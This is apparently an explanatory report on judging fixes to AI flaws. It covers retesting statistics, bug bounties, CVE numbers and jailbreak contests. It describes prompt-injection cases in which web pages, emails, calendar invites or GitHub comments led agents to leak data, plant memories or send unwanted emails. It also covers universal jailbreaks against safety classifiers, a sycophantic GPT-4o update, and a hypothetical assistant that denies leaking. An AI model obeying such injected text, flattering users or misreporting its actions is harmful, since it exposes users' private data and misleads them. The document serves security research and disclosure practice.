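| Alter the standing instructions | The model and its access | Staff rewrite the instructions for another reason | Different behaviour under the same model name |
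| Remove a tool or permission | The tendency to obey, wherever other tools remain | A new feature restores the access | An error when the assistant tries to open the file |
| Ask the user to confirm | The whole attack, if the user clicks "yes" | The vendor adds a "don't ask again" option | A confirmation box |
| Block the route out | The tendency to obey, and any other routes | A new app ships without the block | The line stops arriving, though the assistant may still try to send it |
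| Rewrite the documentation | The product | A later edit drops the warning | A new warning |

Retraining, filters and standing instructions are all meant to change what the model does when it encounters a hostile page. In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained model for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained a second model to write injections. The second model tested them on a simulated copy of the agent and received the agent's reasoning as feedback. In one attack it found, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that had worked.

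Retraining covers far more cases than blocking one reporter's wording, but it makes a behaviour less likely without ruling it out, and OpenAI concedes that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. A partial improvement can also lead the vendor to reject later reports of the same behaviour. If retraining cut a leak from 60 per cent of attempts to 40, a new report of the remaining leak would miss the 50 per cent threshold in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*.

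Standing instructions are much quicker to change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* quotes an OpenAI employee who described the first repair as an "antidote" to a system message with unintended effects. Outsiders can seldom see a repair this clearly, but somebody had extracted the message before and after the change, so Willison could publish the differences.

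OpenAI evidently did not think the new wording was enough. It began withdrawing the whole update on 28 April and restored an earlier version, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also listed changes to training and further guardrails. A rollback is an unusually thorough repair for a fault introduced by an update, but it can't fix the leaking assistant if every earlier version also followed instructions in web pages.

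A filter can block an exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that one odd kind of prompt made ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including a real person's email address and phone number. The researchers noted that OpenAI could easily filter out such prompts or train the model to refuse them, but that this would be "just a patch to the exploit", because the model would still have memorised the data and a different prompt might retrieve it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples, so a filter against one would not have solved the problem.

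The other technical changes limit the damage if the model still obeys hostile text. In May 2026 the browser company Brave told Mozilla that a web page could make Tabstack, Mozilla's web automation service, send a user's conversation to an outside site. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes a repair that stops the agent from filling in free-text or sensitive fields, and from submitting data to a different site, unless the customer has allowed it. Mozilla also labels text from web pages as external before the model reads it.

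Mozilla describes the labels as "structural, not learned". That is true of how the software adds them, but they only work if the model treats labelled text differently, which it may not always do. The block on forms is easier to trust because it applies regardless of the model's output. However, customers can exempt sites they trust or switch off the protection entirely, so two people who test the repaired version with different settings could get opposite results.

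OpenAI has taken a similar approach to web addresses, which can carry private text to whoever runs the site even if the user never sees the page. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses already in a separate index of the public web. For any other address, the agent has to look elsewhere or show the user a warning. OpenAI claims "one specific guarantee" for this safeguard, that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. It does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. In the invented reports about the leaking assistant, the safeguard might stop the web leak, but the assistant could still email the line to a stranger or repeat false news about a shop.

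A repair that adds a confirmation box depends on the user reading it. OpenAI asks Atlas users to review each request carefully, but says in its post about links that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. A researcher who retests such a repair should record separately whether the assistant asked and what happened when she agreed. If she always refuses, she learns very little about users who don't read the box, for whom the leak may be unchanged.

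A documentation change does not alter the AI's behaviour, although some vendors pay for reports that lead to one. A new warning alone should not make a report "resolved" under HackerOne's definition, because anyone can still reproduce the problem.

### First repairs that proved partial

In April 2023, Rehberger, who later found the data leak in Claude, reported to OpenAI that private text could leave ChatGPT when it displayed an image from someone else's server. OpenAI added a check in December, but only to the web version. The iPhone app remained exposed. OpenAI released Mac and Android apps the following year without the check, so the flaw reappeared even though nobody had removed the original fix.

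In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false entries in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. A month later, he planted an entry that made ChatGPT send later conversations to an outsider. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, and Rehberger published his account on Embrace The Red as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. He explained that OpenAI had blocked only the route for sending conversations out, and that web pages could still plant memories.

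"OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT memory vulnerability" would therefore have been true of the leak but not of the planting of memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* later described another way for an attacker to plant memories and extract the user's own, and listed the problem as unpatched.

Rehberger's original demonstration also stopped working in July, about two months before the repair. He then found another version that worked. If he had run only the original in August, he could easily have concluded that OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

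A similar case involved OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that compiles reports from the web and, with permission, from a user's email. On 18 June 2025 the security company Radware reported that a single email could make the agent send private information from the inbox to an outsider. According to the timeline in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI repaired the flaw in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI marked the report resolved on 3 September.

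Radware reported a new attack with much the same effect 23 days later. By then, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, but the new attack could extract the data without altering any. Bugcrowd reproduced it on 30 September, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the report. OpenAI's first restriction seems to have worked as designed, but it covered only one way of getting data out.

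Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can act on web pages, went through more rounds. Brave reported on 25 July 2025 that a page could make the assistant send out a user's private information. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give the following sequence:

- **27 July:** Perplexity made a first repair.
- **28 July:** Brave retested it and found it incomplete.
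- **13 August:** In what Brave called its final test, the vulnerability appeared to be patched.
- **20 August:** Brave published its account, then tested again and added that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that attackers could also reach Comet's assistant through the screenshots that users ask it about. This attack used a new route, so it doesn't show that the August repair had failed at its intended purpose.

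Brave was developing a rival assistant, so it had a commercial interest in showing that Comet was unsafe. But its timeline includes the favourable result of 13 August, which a one-sided account might have left out. That result is also a good reason to cite retests with their dates, because anyone relying on it alone would have concluded that Perplexity had fixed the problem. Brave's later testing found the fix incomplete.

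### Repairs that held

Perplexity did better with a later problem in Comet. On 22 October 2025 the security company Zenity reported that a calendar invitation could lead the assistant to read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an outsider. On 23 January 2026 Perplexity added a rule to the browser's code to stop the assistant from opening any local files. Four days later, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked but found another way to reach the same files. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity verified it on 13 February. The attack still failed when Zenity published *PerplexedBrowser*.

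Zenity calls the rule a "hard boundary" and uses "soft" for the stricter confirmation requests that Perplexity added at the same time. The distinction is useful, although the first hard boundary had a gap. Engineers could find the gap, close it and check the result much as they would with ordinary software, because the rule does not depend on how the model reads a particular invitation. The repair covers only local files, so a page could still mislead the assistant about something else.

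Outside researchers also confirmed a repair to Opera Neon, an AI browser then in early access. Brave reported on 14 October 2025 that a web page could make Neon leak a user's email address. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" on 17 October. Opera says the report was rejected automatically because it lacked written steps, and that its staff noticed the rejection on 20 October. They put a repair into production that night, and about five hours later the researchers confirmed that their demonstration no longer worked.

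This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Opera could reproduce the attack in only 10 per cent of its attempts and neither company published the number of attempts in the retest. If the true rate was 10 per cent, ten attempts in a row would fail 35 per cent of the time even without a repair. It would take 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Opera did deploy a real change, and Brave may have had a higher success rate than Opera, so fewer attempts might have been enough. But readers need the success rate and the number of retest attempts to judge how well the repair worked.

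### How to retest a repair

Suppose a researcher tries her page five times and the assistant leaks the line in three of them. The vendor then tells her that it has fixed the assistant, and she tries five more times without a leak. These results don't establish that the fix worked. If the vendor had changed nothing and three of the ten attempts were going to leak, all three would fall among the first five about one time in twelve.

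She can calculate how many attempts she needs. If the assistant leaked in a share p of runs before the repair, the chance of n clean runs in a row with no repair is (1 − p)^n:

| Rate before the repair | Chance of ten clean runs with no repair | Clean runs needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | 4 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

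But she doesn't know p, the true leak rate. Three leaks in five runs are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with any rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. At 15 per cent, she would need 19 clean runs. Claims of perfect reliability are uncertain too. Radware reports a 100 per cent success rate without giving the number of runs, and ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of 74 per cent.

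Clean runs also give a likely upper limit on the leak rate that remains after the repair. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives this limit, which is close to 3/n when p is small because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No leaks in 60 runs means the remaining rate is probably below 5 per cent, and no leaks in 300 means it is probably below 1 per cent. No number of clean runs can establish that the rate is zero. Even a 1 per cent rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

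A reasonable retest would go as follows:

1. **Measure the rate before reporting.** Sixty runs would be far better than five. The vendor may change the product at any time, and afterwards nobody outside can go back to measure the old version.
2. **Keep the version and settings fixed.** For the retest, only the vendor's repair should differ from the first test. The researcher should use the same app, type of account and permissions, and record the exact version if the product shows it. A model's name is not enough. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. If the vendor offers several apps, each needs its own test, as OpenAI's web-only repair showed.
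3. **Start each run afresh.** She should open a new conversation with memory switched off, so that one run can't influence the next.
4. **Check that each run was a real attempt.** If the page failed to load or the assistant couldn't read the file for some unrelated reason, the run doesn't count. She can check by looking for details from both in the answers to ordinary questions.
5. **Vary the wording.** The original page has to be in the test, because the vendor's claim concerns it, but most of the runs should use new pages.
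6. **Set the number of runs in advance and keep a dated record of all of them.** If she stops as soon as she sees a result she likes, the calculations above no longer apply.

The fifth step matters because repeating one wording can miss a leak that varied wordings would probably reveal. Suppose the repair stops the leak for 95 per cent of possible wordings and does nothing for the other 5 per cent, which still leak every time. If the researcher picks one wording at random and runs it 60 times, she has a 95 per cent chance of seeing no leak. If she runs 60 different wordings once each, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. Both tests use 60 runs, but the first amounts to only one observation about the repair.

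Her new pages are still not a random sample of what an attacker would write. An attacker looks for wording that works, as Radware and Zenity did, and may spend weeks on it. So 60 failures mostly show that the repair withstands pages like hers, though a single successful bypass would prove it incomplete. She should describe how she wrote the pages so readers can judge how hard she tried.

She should also check more than the leak. If the line stops arriving at the server, the vendor may have trained the model to ignore the page's instructions or may only have blocked the connection. She can test which by planting a harmless instruction, such as a request to end the summary with a particular word. If the assistant follows it, the model probably still follows instructions in web pages, and the vendor has only limited what it can send. The assistant may also still leave the page's instructions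 out of its summary, which her report called deceptive.

A useful record might read: "On 3 March, in the web app, the assistant leaked the line in 36 of 60 runs. On 20 June, after the vendor reported a repair, it leaked the line in 3 of 60 runs with the same settings and the same mix of wordings." The second figure is compatible with a true rate from 1 to 14 per cent. The tester could fairly write that the vendor had made the leak much rarer, but not that the vendor had fixed it. She should repeat the test after the next major release and record that result with its own date.

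### Did the report cause the change?

A behaviour that stops soon after it is reported may well have stopped because of the report, as reporters often infer, but vendors change AI products so often that many behaviours would stop anyway. Suppose each routine update has a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure) of making a particular hostile page stop working. After three updates, there is a 49 per cent chance that the page has stopped working, even if nobody at the vendor has read the report. A reporter who waits several months before retesting could easily see that many updates.

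Vendors also find problems themselves. OpenAI attributes its December 2025 update to Atlas to attacks that its own automated testing uncovered. An outsider who reported a similar injection in November and saw it fail in January might have sincerely believed that their report led to the update. The origin of the link safeguard that OpenAI described in January 2026 is less clear. OpenAI published the description six weeks after fixing the flaw used in Radware's second attack, and both the safeguard and the attack concern data leaking through URLs. Radware's reports may have influenced the design, but OpenAI does not attribute the safeguard to any outside report, and other researchers had been reporting such leaks since 2023.

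A vendor's own statement is much better evidence. Mozilla wrote that it had patched Tabstack following Brave's disclosure, and Opera said its staff reproduced Brave's demonstration and deployed a repair the same day. ShadowLeak falls in between. OpenAI marked Radware's report resolved, which connects the report to a repair in its records, but it could have done so even if it was already working on that repair when the report arrived.

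If the vendor won't comment, retesting with varied wording can help show whether the report prompted the change. If only the reported page has stopped working and close paraphrases still succeed, the change was probably a filter written in response to the report rather than a general update. If a wide range of attacks stopped at once, the vendor may have retrained the model for unrelated reasons. Without such evidence, the researcher can accurately write that she reported the leak in March and could no longer reproduce it in June.

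## What a payment, a CVE number or a public credit establishes

A vendor can pay the researcher who reported a flaw, give the flaw a number in the public CVE catalogue, or publicly thank the researcher by name, and it decides each separately. Researchers list all three on CVs and in press releases. In one 2026 case, three vendors paid the same researcher for the same kind of flaw, and none assigned a CVE number.

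### What a payment measures

Reward panels first consider what an attacker could do and to which product. In Google's AI programme, the limit for changing a victim's account or data is $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one, SecurityWeek reports. For theft of sensitive data, the limit falls only in the lowest product tier, to $10,000. The programme's highest awards include bonuses for report quality and novelty, according to TechRadar. The novelty bonus is the part of the payment closest to a judgement about research, so a reporter who received one should mention it separately from the total.

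Microsoft bases the payment on the type of flaw, its severity and the completeness of the report, and pays a tenth of the usual amount for an incomplete report. If the leaking assistant were Copilot, the researcher could receive $600 for an incomplete report rated Important or $12,000 for a complete one rated Critical. She could receive either amount for the same leak, depending on how fully she wrote it up and whether Microsoft counted the request for a summary as user interaction.

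Reward amounts also depend on the supply of reports. In 2026, Google raised its top reward for attacks on the security chip in its phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. It cut standard rewards for Chrome because AI tools had made detailed but low-value reports easy to produce, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Two people who found equally serious Chrome bugs a year apart could therefore have earned different amounts.

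Google paid a record $17.1 million across all its programmes in 2025. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the AI programme's share at $350,000 and all AI-related rewards at $890,000, about 5 per cent of the total. heise online's *Google* gives $390,000 for the AI programme. The programme opened only in October, so its small share is weak evidence of how much Google values AI reports.

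Google's hacking events allow a rough comparison of rewards between fields. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or nearly $6,000 a report. A cloud event in Sunnyvale produced 130 reports and $1.6 million, or about $12,300 a report. This roughly twofold difference does not measure the relative scientific importance of the two fields.

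The smallest payments do not establish that the reporter found a vulnerability, or that any vulnerability was in the vendor's own software. Anthropic's discretionary $100 awards can reward a report that only led to a new warning in its documentation. They also cover vulnerabilities in other companies' software, which those companies repair after Anthropic coordinates the work.

A payment is better evidence than an acknowledgement, because someone with a budget decided the report was worth paying for. Under Anthropic's rules, a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem receives no payment, so a reward for reporting the leaking assistant would suggest that the researcher's steps were usable. The amount would not show how often the leak occurred or whether the model was deceptive. Prizes for universal jailbreaks can support more specific claims, because the company sets the test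 beforehand.

### Who assigns a CVE number

The CVE catalogue lets people in different organisations be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow many kinds of organisation to assign numbers, including vendors, researchers and bounty platforms. To avoid duplicates, the program gives the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the product's vendor, the first opportunity to assign one.

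A flaw can sometimes get a CVE number even if the vendor declines to give it one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, must get somebody else to assign the number. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, also accepts requests from people who discover flaws if they can't reach the vendor or it won't request a number. Vendors sometimes dispute these records after publication. A reader who wants to know whether the vendor agreed should therefore check who assigned the number and whether the record now carries a "disputed" tag.

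The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* bars participating AI companies from assigning CVE numbers to flaws they find in the products of vendors that assign their own.

Under the CVE rules, an assigner should have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. If the assigner can't decide whether one exists after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the problem. It can reject the record later if it concludes that no vulnerability exists.

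Every CVE record must also give the "type or cause" of the flaw, which could easily mislead someone reading about a language model. The assigner usually picks this from a standard list of software weaknesses. For the leaking assistant, the assigner might choose "injection", which would describe how the hostile text worked but would not be evidence for or against the researcher's theory of deception.

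CVE numbers are also common. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,171 in 2025 and forecast about 70,000 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. Assigners should give separate numbers to flaws that vendors can fix independently, so a researcher with five numbers may have found one technique that works in five places. A number for an AI product may not concern the model. A working group on AI reports in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models.

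### Why a finding may have no number

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its November 2025 policy excludes model behaviour and content. It also generally doesn't number problems on its own servers, and it only numbers exploitable flaws that it considers important. If the leaking assistant were part of ChatGPT, the researcher would probably get no number even if OpenAI accepted her whole report and fixed the leak. So the lack of a number isn't evidence against a finding about an OpenAI model's behaviour.

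This policy fits poorly with the CVE Program's rule that assigners must not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. OpenAI could reply that a jailbreak usually breaches nobody's security, which seems fair. It could also reply that customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own servers. That argument is weaker for serious leaks, because the program also recommends assigning numbers to flaws that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers have to act.

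Some jailbreaks would have trouble qualifying for a CVE number even with a more lenient assigner. Under the CVE program's rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique generally doesn't count as a vulnerability, and many content filters arguably fit that description. A new way around one could be an important research result and still not qualify.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft did assign a CVE number to EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for businesses. The security company Aim, which named the flaw, found in January 2025 that an attacker could email an employee and get Copilot to leak the employer's internal data without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft attempted a repair in April but found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. It had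 repaired the flaw by the time Aim published in June, and said that no customers had been affected. Microsoft also published an advisory and classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the catalogue record, which lists Microsoft as the assigner. Microsoft's one-sentence description attributes the leak to "AI command injection" and gives no success rate or version number, so nobody could repeat Aim's test from the record alone. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft had judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the database's analysts made neither judgement. Anyone who quotes a severity score should therefore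 say who assigned it.

Aim drew a much broader conclusion. Its cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that EchoLeak came from a basic design flaw in AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted text together, and that it could affect other companies' agents. The later attacks on Comet and ChatGPT make this quite plausible, but Microsoft asserted none of it in the record, which covers one product. Gruss also said Microsoft had called the finding "super groundbreaking". That is Aim's account of a private conversation. In public, Microsoft was more restrained and thanked Aim for reporting the issue responsibly.

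Microsoft tagged EchoLeak as a flaw in a service that only it hosts. OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign CVE numbers to such flaws, so an identical leak in ChatGPT probably wouldn't have received one.

### Three payments without an advisory

The researcher Aonan Guan, helped by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that text posted on the code-hosting site GitHub could make three AI agents reveal access keys. Anyone with such a key might be able to use the victim's accounts. Guan named the attack "Comment and Control" and reported it to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. All three confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Their responses otherwise had little in common:

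| Vendor | Payment | Vendor's assessment | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, with a severity of 9.4 | Blocked one tool and updated the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Confirmed | Added protective instructions for the model |
| GitHub | $500 | A known architectural limitation | None |

Anthropic's response is the clearest evidence that a payment doesn't measure severity. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal more sensitive keys. After he confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. Anthropic's May 2026 policy may help explain the amount, because it treats flaws in this kind of GitHub integration as "non-core" unless the reporter can show an effect on more important products. But Anthropic paid Guan in November 2025, when its rules may have been different. Google's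 payment of $1,337 seems partly a joke, since 1337 is hacker slang for "elite".

GitHub first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it could not reproduce. It later paid Guan and told him that his work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but still called the problem known. A payment therefore doesn't establish novelty either. Guan describes his work as the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major agents. That may be true, but none of the vendors had to check it before paying him.

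None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. The Next Web argues that people using older versions may never learn they are exposed, because automated scanners look for CVE numbers. Neither news account quotes a vendor explaining the decision. The Next Web attributes it to the industry's lack of an established way to disclose flaws in AI agents, but this seems too generous, because Microsoft had put EchoLeak through the ordinary disclosure process a year earlier.

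The case for a public warning was stronger for Guan's findings than for Aim's, because customers could have limited what the agents were allowed to do, whereas those affected by EchoLeak had no action to take. GitHub's description of the problem as a design limitation suggests a better defence for giving no warning, since a vendor can't tell customers to install a repaired version if none exists. But the CVE Program recommends assigning a number whether or not a fix is available.

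The repairs are hard to judge too. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had left the agent's tools unchanged and that his attack on Anthropic's agent still worked in principle. He had not attempted a full bypass after Anthropic's change, so his claim about Anthropic's agent is an informed prediction. The payments don't show whether the repairs work, because Anthropic and Google could reward the original report without promising that their changes would stop every variation of the attack.

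### Names on acknowledgement pages

Many vendors thank reporters on a public page, sometimes called a hall of fame, or in an advisory, but their requirements differ. Google promises reporters a place on its leaderboard if their report leads it to file an internal security bug. Google's engineers file the bug before the reward panel votes, so a reporter could get this credit without being paid. Microsoft may publicly acknowledge people whose reports don't qualify for a bounty but lead to a fix. Credit from Microsoft on those terms is therefore better evidence of a fix than a place on Google's leaderboard.

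Microsoft's security portal accepts content reports as well as vulnerability reports, so anyone citing the company's acknowledgement of an AI report should say which kind it was. Credit for getting Copilot to produce abusive text would not establish that anyone had crossed a security boundary.

OpenAI and Anthropic tie credit to publication. OpenAI names reporters on request, under an alias if they prefer, in any advisory or release notes it publishes. Anthropic promises to name them, with their permission, in any public disclosure it makes. If it makes none, as with Guan's report, it has nowhere to name the reporter. Missing credit is thus poor evidence that a person didn't find the flaw. For example, Microsoft's part of the EchoLeak record has no credits entry, although a company spokesperson publicly thanked Aim.

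| Signal | Who grants it | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty payment | The vendor | The report earned a reward under the programme's rules | Frequency, cause and scientific importance |
| $100 for a documentation change | Anthropic | The report led to a written warning about a security risk | Whether the product had a vulnerability |
| CVE number from the vendor | The vendor, as assigner | The vendor recognises a vulnerability, or a doubtful case worth cataloguing | Whether other products share it, and the reporter's wider theory |
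| CVE number from someone else | MITRE or another authorised assigner | The assigner judged that the problem belonged in the catalogue | Whether the vendor agrees |
| Place on Google's leaderboard | Google | Google filed an internal security bug | Whether the panel paid and whether Google repaired the flaw |
| Credit in an advisory | The vendor | The named person reported the problem | Whether that person explained it correctly |

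## Bounties that fix the test in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their standing bounties, but both run separate jailbreak contests and announce beforehand what an entrant must achieve. The company names a model and writes a fixed set of questions that it should refuse to answer, usually about biological or chemical weapons. To win, an entrant needs a universal jailbreak that gets an answer to every question. If a grader decides the answers are good enough, the company pays a prize.

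The companies insist on a single technique because of how they expect a novice to misuse a model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that a novice making a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't recognise a wrong answer. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent, an obstacle that a universal jailbreak would remove.

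### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started with a bounty for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first entrant to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, starting from a new conversation, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and both prizes, but added that the prompt must not set off the company's moderation.

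The next contest had only five questions and no advertised second prize. It covered only GPT-5.5 running in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI turned it into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until 27 July, and after that only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI promised to tell participants about later changes, so outsiders may not know which model it is testing now.

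A win in 2026 may be easier than one in 2025 because it takes five questions instead of ten. A technique with a 60 per cent chance on each question gets through five about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for ten. The five questions could be harder, but OpenAI hasn't published either set.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic opened its first contest for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, offering up to $15,000 for breaking safeguards it had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defines a jailbreak as universal if it gets answers to "a defined number of specific harmful questions". Sharma and colleagues, who reported the results, use a broader definition, in which the technique must reliably get highly detailed answers to the "vast majority" of questions in a field. A technique that got answers to nine of the ten contest questions might meet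 this broader definition and still miss the top prize.

Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants to its bounty programme, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active. Participants spent roughly 4,720 hours attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had protected with classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers and block harmful ones. An answer qualified if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports had qualifying answers to all ten questions. Nine had them for more than six, but none had them for more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's.

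Anthropic still paid $95,000 because it scaled rewards to the number of questions answered. Almost $3,000 of that went to people who filled in surveys about their working hours. A payment from this contest therefore isn't proof that the recipient found a universal jailbreak.

One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions. Anthropic traced this to a fault in how it had installed the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That makes sense if the contest tested the classifiers. But a malicious user would still have received the answers, so readers need to know whether a contest tests one safeguard or the whole product.

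In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and tested newer classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 later that month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maximum reached $35,000 in later rounds and that entrants could earn 5 per cent more for each especially detailed answer.

### The public challenge of February 2025

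Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

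Anthropic judged only one of the four techniques universal. It called another borderline, partly because the entrant had to adapt it substantially for some questions. The other two entrants each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. So even with the questions fixed, someone had to decide how much a technique could change and still count as the same one.

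Anthropic did not fix the prizes at the start of its jailbreak challenge. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won these prizes, and Anthropic then chose to reward two other entrants, bringing the total to $55,000. All four can therefore say they won money in the challenge, but only one can claim an undisputed universal jailbreak.

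Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether they shared enough details. But it refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and about 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had run the grader again. Most of the affected participants had resubmitted, and Anthropic regraded the work of the two who got stuck on the last question. The error rate is reassuringly small, but it mostly measures the grader's consistency rather than its ability to recognise a dangerous answer.

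Anthropic has since replaced the system it tested, which used separate classifiers to check questions and answers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first uses a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, to decide which exchanges need a closer look. They tested this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Fable 5 followed in June 2026 with further safeguards, and Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards that August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that the update cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

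### What a win establishes

The winner of the 2025 challenge can say, "My technique got detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the February 2025 classifiers." This is much more specific than "Anthropic accepted my report". Anthropic chose the claim before the entrant tested it, so the entrant could not leave out a question that failed or decide afterwards that a vague answer was good enough. Readers also know which version the entrant broke.

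A dispute over Fable 5 shows what can happen without a test fixed in advance. A researcher shared examples of the model's supposed output. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic concluded Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In a contest, the company supplies the access and keeps the logs, so it can establish which model answered. The rules also specify how much detail is enough, so there is less to dispute afterwards.

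A vendor could write a similar test for the leaking assistant by planting lines in ten private files and offering a prize for one web page that gets the assistant to leak all ten. The rules could also award the prize only if the assistant denies the transfer when the user asks about it. If the researcher won, she would have good evidence that the leak was general and that the assistant gave false answers about it. She still couldn't be sure that the assistant was deceiving anyone, because it might have had no accurate record of what it sent.

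### What a win leaves open

Winning a bounty may not establish that the technique is reliable. Suppose a technique works half the time on each of ten questions. The chance that it works on all ten at the first attempt is about one in a thousand, but if the entrant may try each question up to five times, the chance rises to 73 per cent. OpenAI's published rules require a new conversation but don't limit the number of attempts.

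Graders can also give high scores to weak answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the 2024 contest succeeded mainly by exploiting the scoring, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Their grader looked for details common in the unguarded model's answers, so an answer could repeat that model's mistakes and still earn points. Jailbreaks may also make a model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one and to 49 per cent with the other.

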